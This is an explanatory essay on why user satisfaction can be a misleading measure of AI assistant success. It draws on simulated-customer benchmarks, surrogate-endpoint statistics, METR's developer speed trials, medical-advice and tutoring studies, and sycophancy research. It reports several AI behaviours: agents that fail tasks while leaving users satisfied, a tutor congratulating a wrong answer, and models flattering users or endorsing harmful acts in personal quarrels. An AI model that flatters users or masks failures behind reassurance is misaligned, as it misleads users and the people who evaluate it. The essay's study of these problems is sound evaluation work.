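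Averaging four judges again produced 27 mistakes on the close pairs, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same ones. Refusing to choose when the gap between two scores was within its margin of error cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left at least half of the close pairs undecided. For those pairs, a team has to check outcomes or accept that it doesn't know which agent is better.

### How far these results reach

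The 57.5% figure does not estimate the share of satisfied customers whom AI agents fail in practice, because the sample was designed to include many failures. If 10% of an airline's real sessions fail, an equally uninformative rating would give a satisfied-but-failed rate of about 10%.

The panel members were also reading about somebody else's problem. They had instructions to rate the feeling of being served rather than the mechanics. These included a warning that an agent can feel great to deal with without solving anything, which comes close to telling the panel to ignore success. A real customer rating a session overall may give more weight to whether the agent solved the problem, at least when she can tell.

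The model playing the customers also affected the results. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced it with a model from another company, the agents' success rate in matched shop sessions fell from 32% to 21%. Among sessions the shopper approved, the share that had failed rose from 52.9% to 69.8%, though the higher overall failure rate would account for much of that rise.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing human evidence, from 450 conversations between paid crowd workers and AI maths tutors. The workers picked a problem, worked through it with the tutor, submitted an answer that could be marked right or wrong, and rated the tutor from 1 to 10.

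Bodhwani and colleagues examined 50 of these conversations. Users had rated 31 of them at least 8 out of 10, but 12 of those 31 ended with a wrong answer. In one conversation, which the user rated 10 out of 10, the problem was to find how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor worked out that one player makes 30 passes, which gives 330 in total, but then congratulated the user on an answer of 165.

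So real people also give high ratings to sessions that fail. But Bodhwani and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 sessions failed, and without that base rate, the 38.7% failure rate among highly rated sessions is hard to interpret. If 60% of all the sessions had ended with a wrong answer, a high rating would have been quite a good sign. They instead compare the 38.7% with a ceiling of 20%, and by that standard the high ratings weren't reliable enough to act on.

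In the tutoring data, results and ratings also depended a lot on the user. Dou and colleagues found 34 pairs of people who had worked on the same problem with the same tutor. In 35.3% of the pairs, only one person got the answer right, and in 55.9% their ratings differed by more than a point. A company comparing two tutors therefore needs many students and has to assign them at random, or it may mistake differences between the students for differences between the tutors.

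### How satisfaction can rise while success falls

Suppose a company has followed the steps and found that satisfied sessions succeed more often than dissatisfied ones. It still can't assume that a version with more satisfied users succeeds more often. Here is an invented case with 1,000 sessions for each version:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that succeeded | 700 | 660 |
| Successes that users rated satisfying | 80% | 90% |
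| Failures that users rated satisfying | 40% | 60% |
| Satisfied users overall | 68% | 79.8% |
| Satisfied sessions that succeeded | 82.4% | 74.4% |
| Dissatisfied sessions that succeeded | 43.8% | 32.7% |

In both versions, a session is much more likely to have succeeded if the user was satisfied than if the user was dissatisfied. Yet satisfaction is almost 12 points higher in version B than in version A, while success is 4 points lower. Version B might be warmer, so that people rate it more kindly whether or not the session succeeds.

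Let p be the share of sessions that succeed, h the share of successes that satisfy users, and f the share of failures that do. Overall satisfaction is

$$S = f + p\,(h - f)$$

Comparing S between two versions shows which has the higher p only if h and f are about the same in both. If users had rated B's sessions the way they rated A's, satisfaction with B would have been 0.4 + 0.66 × 0.4, or 66.4%. The drop in success alone would have lowered satisfaction by 1.6 points, but the kinder ratings raised it by 13.4. So a small change in tone can hide a substantial loss of success. If the company used A's h and f to calculate B's success rate from its satisfaction, it would get 99.5% instead of 66%.

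Checking within each version wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rating appears to predict outcomes reasonably well in both (the AUC is 0.70 for A and 0.65 for B).

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) reports that the failure rate among high-scoring conversations differs between models, though the score measures how well an agent met its social goals rather than user satisfaction. Among conversations with a goal score of at least 8, 16.7% of those by Gemini 3.7 Flash and 69.9% of those by Qwen3-8B failed a separate check of the result, so a high score usually accompanied success for Gemini and failure for Qwen.

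Satisfaction can still be a good guide when systems differ widely. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compares voice assistants on tasks with steps that a program can verify. Across the assistants, the share of steps completed correlated at 0.87 with users' average satisfaction. However, one assistant completed 64.1% of the steps and averaged 4.27 out of 6 in satisfaction, while another completed 61.2% and averaged 4.43. Differences this small may be partly due to chance.

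### What medicine learned about surrogates

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Measuring survival in a trial takes years, so they often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure that they expect to predict the outcome. Cancer trials commonly use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

The best-known failure involved a drug for irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved it because it reduced these irregularities, which were associated with a higher risk of death from heart disease. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that later trials found the drug increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. The same happens with Version B, where satisfaction is the surrogate.

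*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the surrogate paradox can occur even when surrogate and outcome are perfectly correlated. For example, a session's true value might always equal its rating under the old version, and its rating minus 2 under the new one. The correlation is then perfect within each version, but if the new version raises the average rating by 1, it lowers the average true value by 1.

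Under the definition that the statistician Ross Prentice gave in 1989, a test for no treatment effect on a surrogate must also be a valid test for no effect on the true outcome. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the methods, he turned this into three conditions that researchers could check: the surrogate must predict the outcome, any effect on the surrogate must bring an effect on the outcome, and the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Under the last condition, once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they had doesn't help you predict their outcome.

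Satisfaction fails that condition in the example. 82.4% of satisfied users of A succeeded, compared with 74.4% of satisfied users of B, so the success rate among satisfied users still depends on the version they used.

Prentice's condition is stricter than a company needs if it only wants to avoid the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. In terms of an assistant, they are:

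- Higher ratings go with better outcomes.
- The new version raises ratings, or at least doesn't lower them, across the whole scale.
- Among sessions with the same rating, the new version does at least as well as the old one.

Version B meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because it does worse among both satisfied and dissatisfied users. It would also fail the third if it had learned to reassure people whose task had gone wrong.

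Passing such tests doesn't prove that pleasing users causes success. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* stresses that a surrogate and an outcome can share causes that the criteria don't account for. For instance, easy tasks make both satisfaction and success more likely.

To test the third condition for A and B, the company has to know which of their sessions succeeded. By then it already knows which version succeeds more often, so the test is useful only if its result also applies to later versions that nobody has checked.

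### Learning from past experiments

Companies that run many experiments can check whether satisfaction and outcomes moved together across past experiments. Each experiment is one data point, made up of its effect on satisfaction and its effect on outcomes.

In *The Surrogate Index*, the economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combined several short-term results into one prediction of a long-term result. For a job-training programme in California, they found that employment in the first six quarters could stand in for nine years of data on average employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. A company could similarly combine a user's rating with signs such as whether she came back the next day to ask for the same thing.

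*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the surrogate index method. First, nothing unmeasured can influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare, which random assignment ensures. Second, the short-term results must capture the treatment's whole effect on the long-term results, as Prentice required. Third, the link between short-term and long-term results must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. The second and third assumptions are doubtful for an AI assistant because a new version can change how people rate it.

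Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, avoid assumptions about causes and treat the new experiment as one more draw from the same pool as the old ones. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the outcome:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

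Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the outcome. The signal is how much the true effects on the proxy vary across experiments. The noise is the variance of the error in measuring a single experiment's effect on the proxy, and it is smaller in larger experiments.

Suppose an assistant's satisfaction score has an r of 0.5 and a human review of finished work has an r of 0.9, but reviewers' scores are much noisier. The numbers are invented:

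| Sessions in the experiment | Noise/signal, satisfaction | Quality, satisfaction | Noise/signal, review | Quality, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 5 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

Satisfaction is slightly better in the small experiment and much worse in the large one, so a company can't choose one proxy for every experiment. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends the idea to experiments that can measure the true outcome, though imprecisely. Its method combines the outcome with the proxy, and the proxy should get more weight the more closely it has followed the outcome in past experiments.

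Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 experiments from a recommendation system. Their best combination of three proxies had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. Even a carefully chosen proxy was therefore a weak guide to any one experiment's effect on the long-term result.

Past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. If patient users happen to be more common in one group, both satisfaction and success may be higher there even if the new version has no effect. In the paper's synthetic illustration, the true effects have a correlation of only 0.2, but large measurement errors with a correlation of 0.7 raise the correlation between the measured effects to about 0.53. One remedy is to split each experiment in half at random, then compare the change in satisfaction in one half with the change in success in the other.

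*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, who largely agreed that the short-run and long-run effects of a change rarely have opposite signs. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that in tests at Netflix, predictions from 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as 63 days of data about 95% of the time. The predictions were less good at finding the changes worth launching, catching 79% and 65% of them in the two results reported.

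This is some reassurance, but these platforms mostly compared a measure with later values of the same measure. Satisfaction and task success are different things, so they may diverge more often. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the exceptions. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, mainly those targeting clickbait and pages built to carry adverts. The group's activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. A change that makes an assistant more pleasing but not more useful seems closer to this case than to an ordinary product change.

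Participants also thought that a proxy works well only for the kind of experiment it came from. A link between satisfaction and outcomes that held when a company changed its search tool may not hold when it changes the assistant's tone.

Most teams building an assistant won't have hundreds of past experiments, but they can still use ratings to get more out of a few checked outcomes. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, show how to do this without assuming that the surrogate captures the whole effect. In the simplest version, the company checks a random sample of B's satisfied sessions and another of its dissatisfied ones. If 74.4% of the first and 32.7% of the second succeeded, then B's success rate is

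$$0.798 \times 0.744 + 0.202 \times 0.327 \approx 0.66$$

If the company divides its checks between the two groups in proportion to their size, the ratings reduce the number of checks it needs by only about an eighth. The estimate remains right even though B's users rate generously, because the company has measured how generous they are.

### What to do when the measures disagree

When satisfaction favours one version and success favours the other, the next step is to read sessions where the two measures conflict. In version B, 204 sessions failed but left the user satisfied, and 66 succeeded but left the user dissatisfied. Fifty from each group would be a reasonable start, mixed with some sessions where the measures agree so that reviewers can't guess what they are supposed to find.

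When a user is satisfied with a failed task, she may have missed something, and showing her the result can help to find out. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users judged that 56% of 800 failed tasks were done when the agent reported back, but only 27% after they checked the website. Some of the remaining sessions may not be failures, such as those in which the agent correctly left a draft unsent.

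When a user is dissatisfied with a success, the outcome measure may also be at fault. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) scores simulated conversations on both the task and the user's own needs. Of 4,594 conversations that passed the task check, 43.8% left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. For example, an assistant could write a correct program but wrongly explain the step the user wanted to understand. Simulated users designed to doubt themselves had the highest average task score of any group and the lowest average needs score. They wanted the assistant to check a fact against their account or order record, which evidently didn't count toward the task score. The right response is to add the missing need to the standard for success.

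Other cases where the task succeeded but the user was dissatisfied need no correction. A customer may be annoyed because the agent followed the rules and refused her a refund. Another may be annoyed because a correct booking took forty minutes, which is a real fault that the database check can't detect.

If the readers find mistakes in the outcome check, the company should fix the check and rerun it on every session from both versions. Suppose a quarter of B's satisfied failures turn out to be successes. Correcting only those 51 would raise B's success rate from 66% to 71.1% and put it ahead of A. But the same mistake may affect B's dissatisfied failures and all of A's failures, and correcting those too could put A ahead again.

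Satisfaction and outcomes may still conflict after the company has made its measures as good as it can. Some losses are too serious for higher satisfaction to make up for, so the company should set limits before it sees the results. The airline might require that a new version's success rate be no more than two percentage points below the current version's, and set a separate limit for wrong charges.

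The limit should apply to the whole plausible range, not just the best estimate. B's success rate is 4 points lower than A's, with a 95% interval from 8.1 points lower to 0.1 higher, so the airline can't rule out a serious loss and shouldn't release B. The airline would need to check about 4,000 sessions of each version to reduce the margin of error to two points. It can use satisfaction to choose between versions that stay within the limit.

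Subtracting the known bias from a satisfaction score may not work for new types of customer. Bodhwani and colleagues tried a similar correction by reweighting the supervisor's scores for different types of customer. This improved the correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data they used to set the weights. On types of customer they had held back, the correlation was 0.68, worse than with no correction.

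They recommend repeating the full check when there is a new judge or simulator, a different set of candidate agents, or a choice between nearly equal agents, rather than on fixed dates. For a company with real users, a new kind of customer or task, or a change in the assistant's tone, is an equally good reason to repeat it.

Between full checks, it takes almost no effort to have a program confirm that each conversation ended normally. This caught every failure in which the agent stopped midway. But 96.5% of the failures among the 25 agents came in conversations that ended normally, so the program would have missed them.

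## When users cannot tell that the work has failed

Showing customers their actual bookings and orders would expose many failures like those of the airline and shop agents. But even users who see everything the assistant does can misjudge how long the task would have taken without help, whether the answer was right, or how much they learned.

### Developers who believed they were faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI tools save programmers time and whether the programmers can tell. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated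 coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

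The developers weren't simply bad at estimating time. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it, so they could tell a big job from a small one. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so a developer who wants to know what AI saved has to imagine one of the two times. Suppose a task needs 100 minutes without AI and therefore takes 119 with it. For 119 minutes to be a saving of 20%, the time without AI would have to be

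$$\frac{119}{1 - 0.20} \approx 149 \text{ minutes}$$

A developer who knew how long the task took with AI must therefore have overestimated the unassisted time by almost half. Some developers may instead have remembered the AI sessions as shorter than they were. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, checking output, waiting and doing nothing visible, and some of that time may not have felt like work.

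Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, though they call this analysis speculative. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, and much of the knowledge needed to change them wasn't written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one wasted at least an hour on a problem with AI before solving it himself. The fifth explanation is that developers misjudged the AI's effect on their speed. They were free to ignore it and would probably have done so more often if they had noticed it was slowing them down.

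The trial compared developers' beliefs about speed with measured speed, but did not test their satisfaction. After it ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some said working with AI took less effort, though another noticed no difference. A developer who prefers 119 easy minutes to 100 hard ones can reasonably be satisfied with a slower tool.

Users can be satisfied with a coding tool even when they say it saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) describes a survey of 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot. Of these, 86% were satisfied, yet around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. More than 100 engineers who reported saving over two hours a week were neutral or dissatisfied.

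People can also underestimate how much a tool helps. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier experiment on a small, well-defined task, writing a basic web server. Programmers with Copilot finished about 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. Despite underestimating their gain, they were willing to pay significantly more for a new version of Copilot than programmers who hadn't used it, according to *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026).

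In both experiments, people reported a moderate gain, but the measured effect was a loss in one and a large gain in the other. Two experiments are too few to establish a pattern, but the results fit what we would expect if people judged speed by their general impression of a tool. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) cites a large study of Copilot users in which perceived productivity was strongly related to how often people accepted suggestions. People notice the help when they accept a suggestion, but they may mistake the time they later spend fixing it for ordinary programming.

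Other research also suggests that self-reports are somewhat optimistic. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that results based on developers' perceptions were positive more often than objective or statistically tested results were. The studies covered different people and tasks, so this comparison doesn't show how mistaken any particular developer was.

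### Later tools and the missing comparison

The slowdown in early 2025 does not describe current tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task with little supervision. METR (2026) published the new estimates in February:

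| Experiment | Measured effect of AI on time | 95% interval | Gain developers believed they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 20% less time |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | Not reported |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | Not reported |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

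For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. If AI makes no difference to six of them and halves the time for the other four, it would cut her total from ten hours to eight, a saving of 20%. If she keeps three of those four out of the experiment, the remaining seven tasks take 6.5 hours with AI instead of seven, and the measured saving falls to 7%.

Agents also make time harder to measure, because a developer can start one on a task and do something else while it works. Some participants told METR that they couldn't easily say how long such a task had taken. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR therefore treats the new figures as weak evidence of how much faster people have become.

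METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median estimates were only 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

Respondents can report a larger gain in speed than in value without contradicting themselves. Suppose a researcher would spend a 40-hour week on analysis without AI. With AI, the same analysis takes her 20 hours, and she spends the other 20 building data dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only 40% as much as the analysis, she has produced 1.4 times the value. Her speed gain counts all 80 hours of dashboard work,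 even though she would not have built the dashboards without AI.

The value figures are open to doubt too. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. It found public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR approached by email responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

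Nobody appears to have measured the gap between developers' perceived and actual speed again. METR says it knows of only one study, its own trial from early 2025, that collected survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure. The February update doesn't compare the new developers' beliefs with their measured speed. Respondents to the 2026 survey thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, roughly when the original trial found a slowdown. However, they were different people, and the question was about value rather than speed.

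The closest thing to a new comparison is an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven members of METR's technical staff in January 2026. METR used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, then divided this by the time the staff member spent. The resulting time-savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Several staff members also gave their own estimates, all lower than those from the transcripts.

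This could mean that people now underestimate the help they get, but the comparison is between two estimates. When METR checked the language model against 34 human estimates, the model usually predicted longer times. It also tended to count a task as successful if the user quit without complaining, and a satisfaction survey has the same flaw when silence is counted as approval. Developers could be badly wrong about speed in early 2025, but we don't know whether they still are.

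### Changes that build up slowly

Developers may also overlook changes in how they work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared activity logs from 800 developers with a survey of 62. The logs came from JetBrains programming tools and covered October 2022 to October 2024. Half of the 800 used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024, and the other half never used it.

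In the survey, 82.3% said AI had made them more productive and 71% were satisfied with their AI tools. But 53.2% saw no change in how often they switched between tasks or trains of thought, and half saw no change in how often they edited their code. The logs show growing activity of both kinds among the AI users:

| Monthly activity | Average change each month, AI users | Average change each month, non-users |
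|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Returns to the programming window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

When the monthly number of returns grows by 6.4 each month, the change is hard to notice from one month to the next. After two years, it adds up to about 150 more returns a month, or seven every working day. Someone whose habits change this gradually may not clearly remember the old ones.

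The study doesn't show that this happened, however. JetBrains recruited the survey respondents separately from the devices in the logs, so no one's answers can be checked against their own behaviour. The logs and the survey also measure different things, as Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can return to the programming window many times while thinking about one problem, and can type more without achieving more. Sergeyuk and colleagues still attribute the gap to general limits on people's ability to assess themselves, which goes further than their data allow.

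### Medical advice that people couldn't use

Misjudging whether an answer is correct can do more damage than misjudging speed, because people act on the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a trial led from the University of Oxford. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked them to respond as if the symptoms were their own. Participants chose a course of action on a five-step scale, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that influenced their choice.

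The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten situations, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

Participants in each group with a language model chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. If a third of the people with a language model named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

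The models themselves knew much more than the participants' answers suggest:

| Who named at least one relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 91% to 99% |
| Model talking with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Some of the drop came from what participants left out. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant, whose case was gallstones, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A person who doesn't know these details matter has no reason to notice they are missing, or to suspect that including them would have changed the answer.

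Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Choosing well takes the medical knowledge that people go to a chatbot to get. One participant relied on the fact that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

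Users also can't tell from a single conversation how unreliable the advice is. Two participants told GPT-4o about nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person could have read the reply carefully without finding any sign that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

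Bean and colleagues did not ask participants how satisfied they were with the conversations, so the trial shows that outcomes were poor but not that users were wrongly satisfied. They asked about confidence, trust, reliance on different sources and willingness to recommend language models to family and friends. Participants were more confident when they had chosen the right course of action, so they had some sense of how well they had done. But those with GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had done no better on one question and worse on the other. This hints at misplaced approval, though the question was about language models in general, and the groups using the other two models did not differ from the control group in this way.

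The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its results don't describe today's models. More medical knowledge alone might not help much, because even the older models usually named a relevant condition when they had all the facts. A model that asked better questions could help more, but testing that would require real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their success in a given case did not predict how well people did in it. Tests with simulated customers may likewise overestimate how much real customers notice.

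### Feeling taught and being taught

Users can misjudge even their own learning. In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared how much Harvard physics students learned with how much they felt they had learned. Some students heard a polished lecture, while others worked on the same material in small groups before the instructor explained it. The students then switched formats for a second topic. They scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test after the group work, but felt they had learned more from the lecture, by a similar margin.

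Students can mistake following a clear lecture for being able to produce the argument themselves. When they work on a problem, they notice gaps in their understanding, so they feel less capable even though they are learning more. An AI tutor that gives fluent explanations on request could mislead students in the same way.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Ordinary chat raised practice scores by 48% compared with practising without AI, and the hinting version raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used ordinary chat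 scored 17% lower, and those who had used the hinting version scored about the same.

The students didn't notice this. Those who had used ordinary chat didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the hinting version thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A page of correct practice answers is good evidence that a student can do the work herself if she practised alone, but not if an assistant helped her.

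Novice programmers can make the same mistake. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* cites work on an "illusion of competence", in which novices using AI tools greatly overestimated their understanding of the generated code and their programming ability. The problem is older than language models, since the survey notes that spreadsheet users had earlier overestimated the correctness of values the software filled in for them.

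GPT-4 is now an old model, but a more recent study also found a loss of learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%.

Good tutoring can also please students. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues reported that Harvard physics students learned more in less time with a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class, and felt more engaged and motivated. We therefore can't tell from a high rating alone whether a tutor helped students learn, as this one did, or did the work for them.

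People may also dislike the features that protect them from mistakes. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, reports an experiment in which people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. Some versions of the system made people think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice or wait for it to appear. People followed wrong advice less often with these versions than when they were just shown a recommendation and an explanation. But they gave the least favourable ratings to the versions that reduced this over-reliance most.

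That experiment predates today's chat assistants, so its numbers are a poor guide to them, but the reason for the low ratings probably still applies. People feel the effort of checking immediately, but they may never learn what mistake it prevented. A company that kept whichever design users liked best could end up removing its most effective safeguards.

### Whether experience corrects the error

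Users who keep losing time or getting bad advice will probably notice eventually and give lower ratings if they can see the failures and easily trace them to the assistant, as when a recipe fails at dinner or a script crashes. This is less likely when they never find out how the work turned out, or have nothing to compare the result with.

METR's developers did dozens of hours of work during the trial, yet their estimate of the time AI saved moved only from 24% to 20%. The slowdown was similar across their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Becker and colleagues found a speed-up on tasks developers did after more than 50 hours, but had too little data to draw strong conclusions.

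Careful records might not help a single developer much. The trial's interval of 2% to 39% is a margin of about 18.5 points either way, from 246 tasks. Margins shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so for 15 tasks, about the average per developer, the margin would be

$$18.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{246}{15}} \approx 75 \text{ points}$$

With so much uncertainty, a developer couldn't tell from her own work whether a tool had halved the time her tasks took or slowed her down by a fifth. The calculation is rough, since one person's tasks may vary less than those of 16 people. But it suggests that a company could learn how a tool affects speed by randomising tasks across a large team, even if none of its developers could learn this from their own work.

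Feedback can be misleading even when it arrives. Most headaches pass whatever a chatbot recommends, so a user who gets careless advice will usually recover and may give the advice some of the credit. The rare user whose headache comes from a bleed around the brain will find out that the advice was bad, but too late to benefit. Students get exam results, but don't learn what they would have scored if they had practised alone.

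Published measurements may help people correct misjudgments that their own experience can't reveal. In the 2026 survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly suspects that this is because its staff knew about its earlier findings, though their work may also differ from other people's. What people learn from such measurements can go out of date, particularly if training makes a new version of an assistant more convincing while users are still judging it by the old one.

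A company can also give users the comparison they lack. A tutoring service could set a short weekly quiz with the assistant switched off and show students their results next to their practice scores. If it then asked for a rating, students would at least know how much they could do alone.

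## When a session pleases the user and harms them or others

A student who sees her quiz results next to her practice scores can correct her rating of a tutor. Other users read the whole session, overlook nothing, and like it, but the harm comes later or falls on somebody else.

Suppose a man quarrels with his sister over who should look after their mother, then tells an AI assistant his side and asks whether he was wrong. The assistant says he has every right to be angry and drafts a message telling his sister she has always been selfish. He reads every word, finds it fair, gives the session five stars and sends the message. Unlike the airline customer, he could see everything the assistant did. But his rating can't reflect what he will think of the message next month or how it will affect his sister.

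### Advice that takes the user's side

An assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often this happens when people ask for personal advice. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, more than 11,000 prompts. They then counted how many replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, excluding replies that took no clear position.

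On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher. On statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Voters had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

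The paper's headline figure is that AI endorses users 49% more often than people do. This seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The human rate was zero because the researchers chose posts where voters had sided against the user, so any disagreement with the voters counts as siding with the user. The AI rate of 51% on these posts therefore doesn't show on its own whether a model is flattering users or is merely erratic.

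The experiments with people give better evidence of harm. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person Reddit voters had blamed in one of four quarrels, without knowing about the vote. The researchers randomly gave them either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the voters. In a third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns talking to a sycophantic or a critical model about a real quarrel from their past. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

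This table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on scales from 1 to 7, after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one:

| What people rated | Imagined quarrel, tone of reply varied | Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
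| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more and often described it as objective or fair. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less and rate it lower, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

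In the live chats, people rated the quality of flattering replies about 9% higher than that of critical ones, which implies that people who had just heard criticism still rated the reply at around 5 out of 7. A company that tested both models on a few hundred users and kept the better-rated one would probably choose the flattering model, which left people less willing to apologise.

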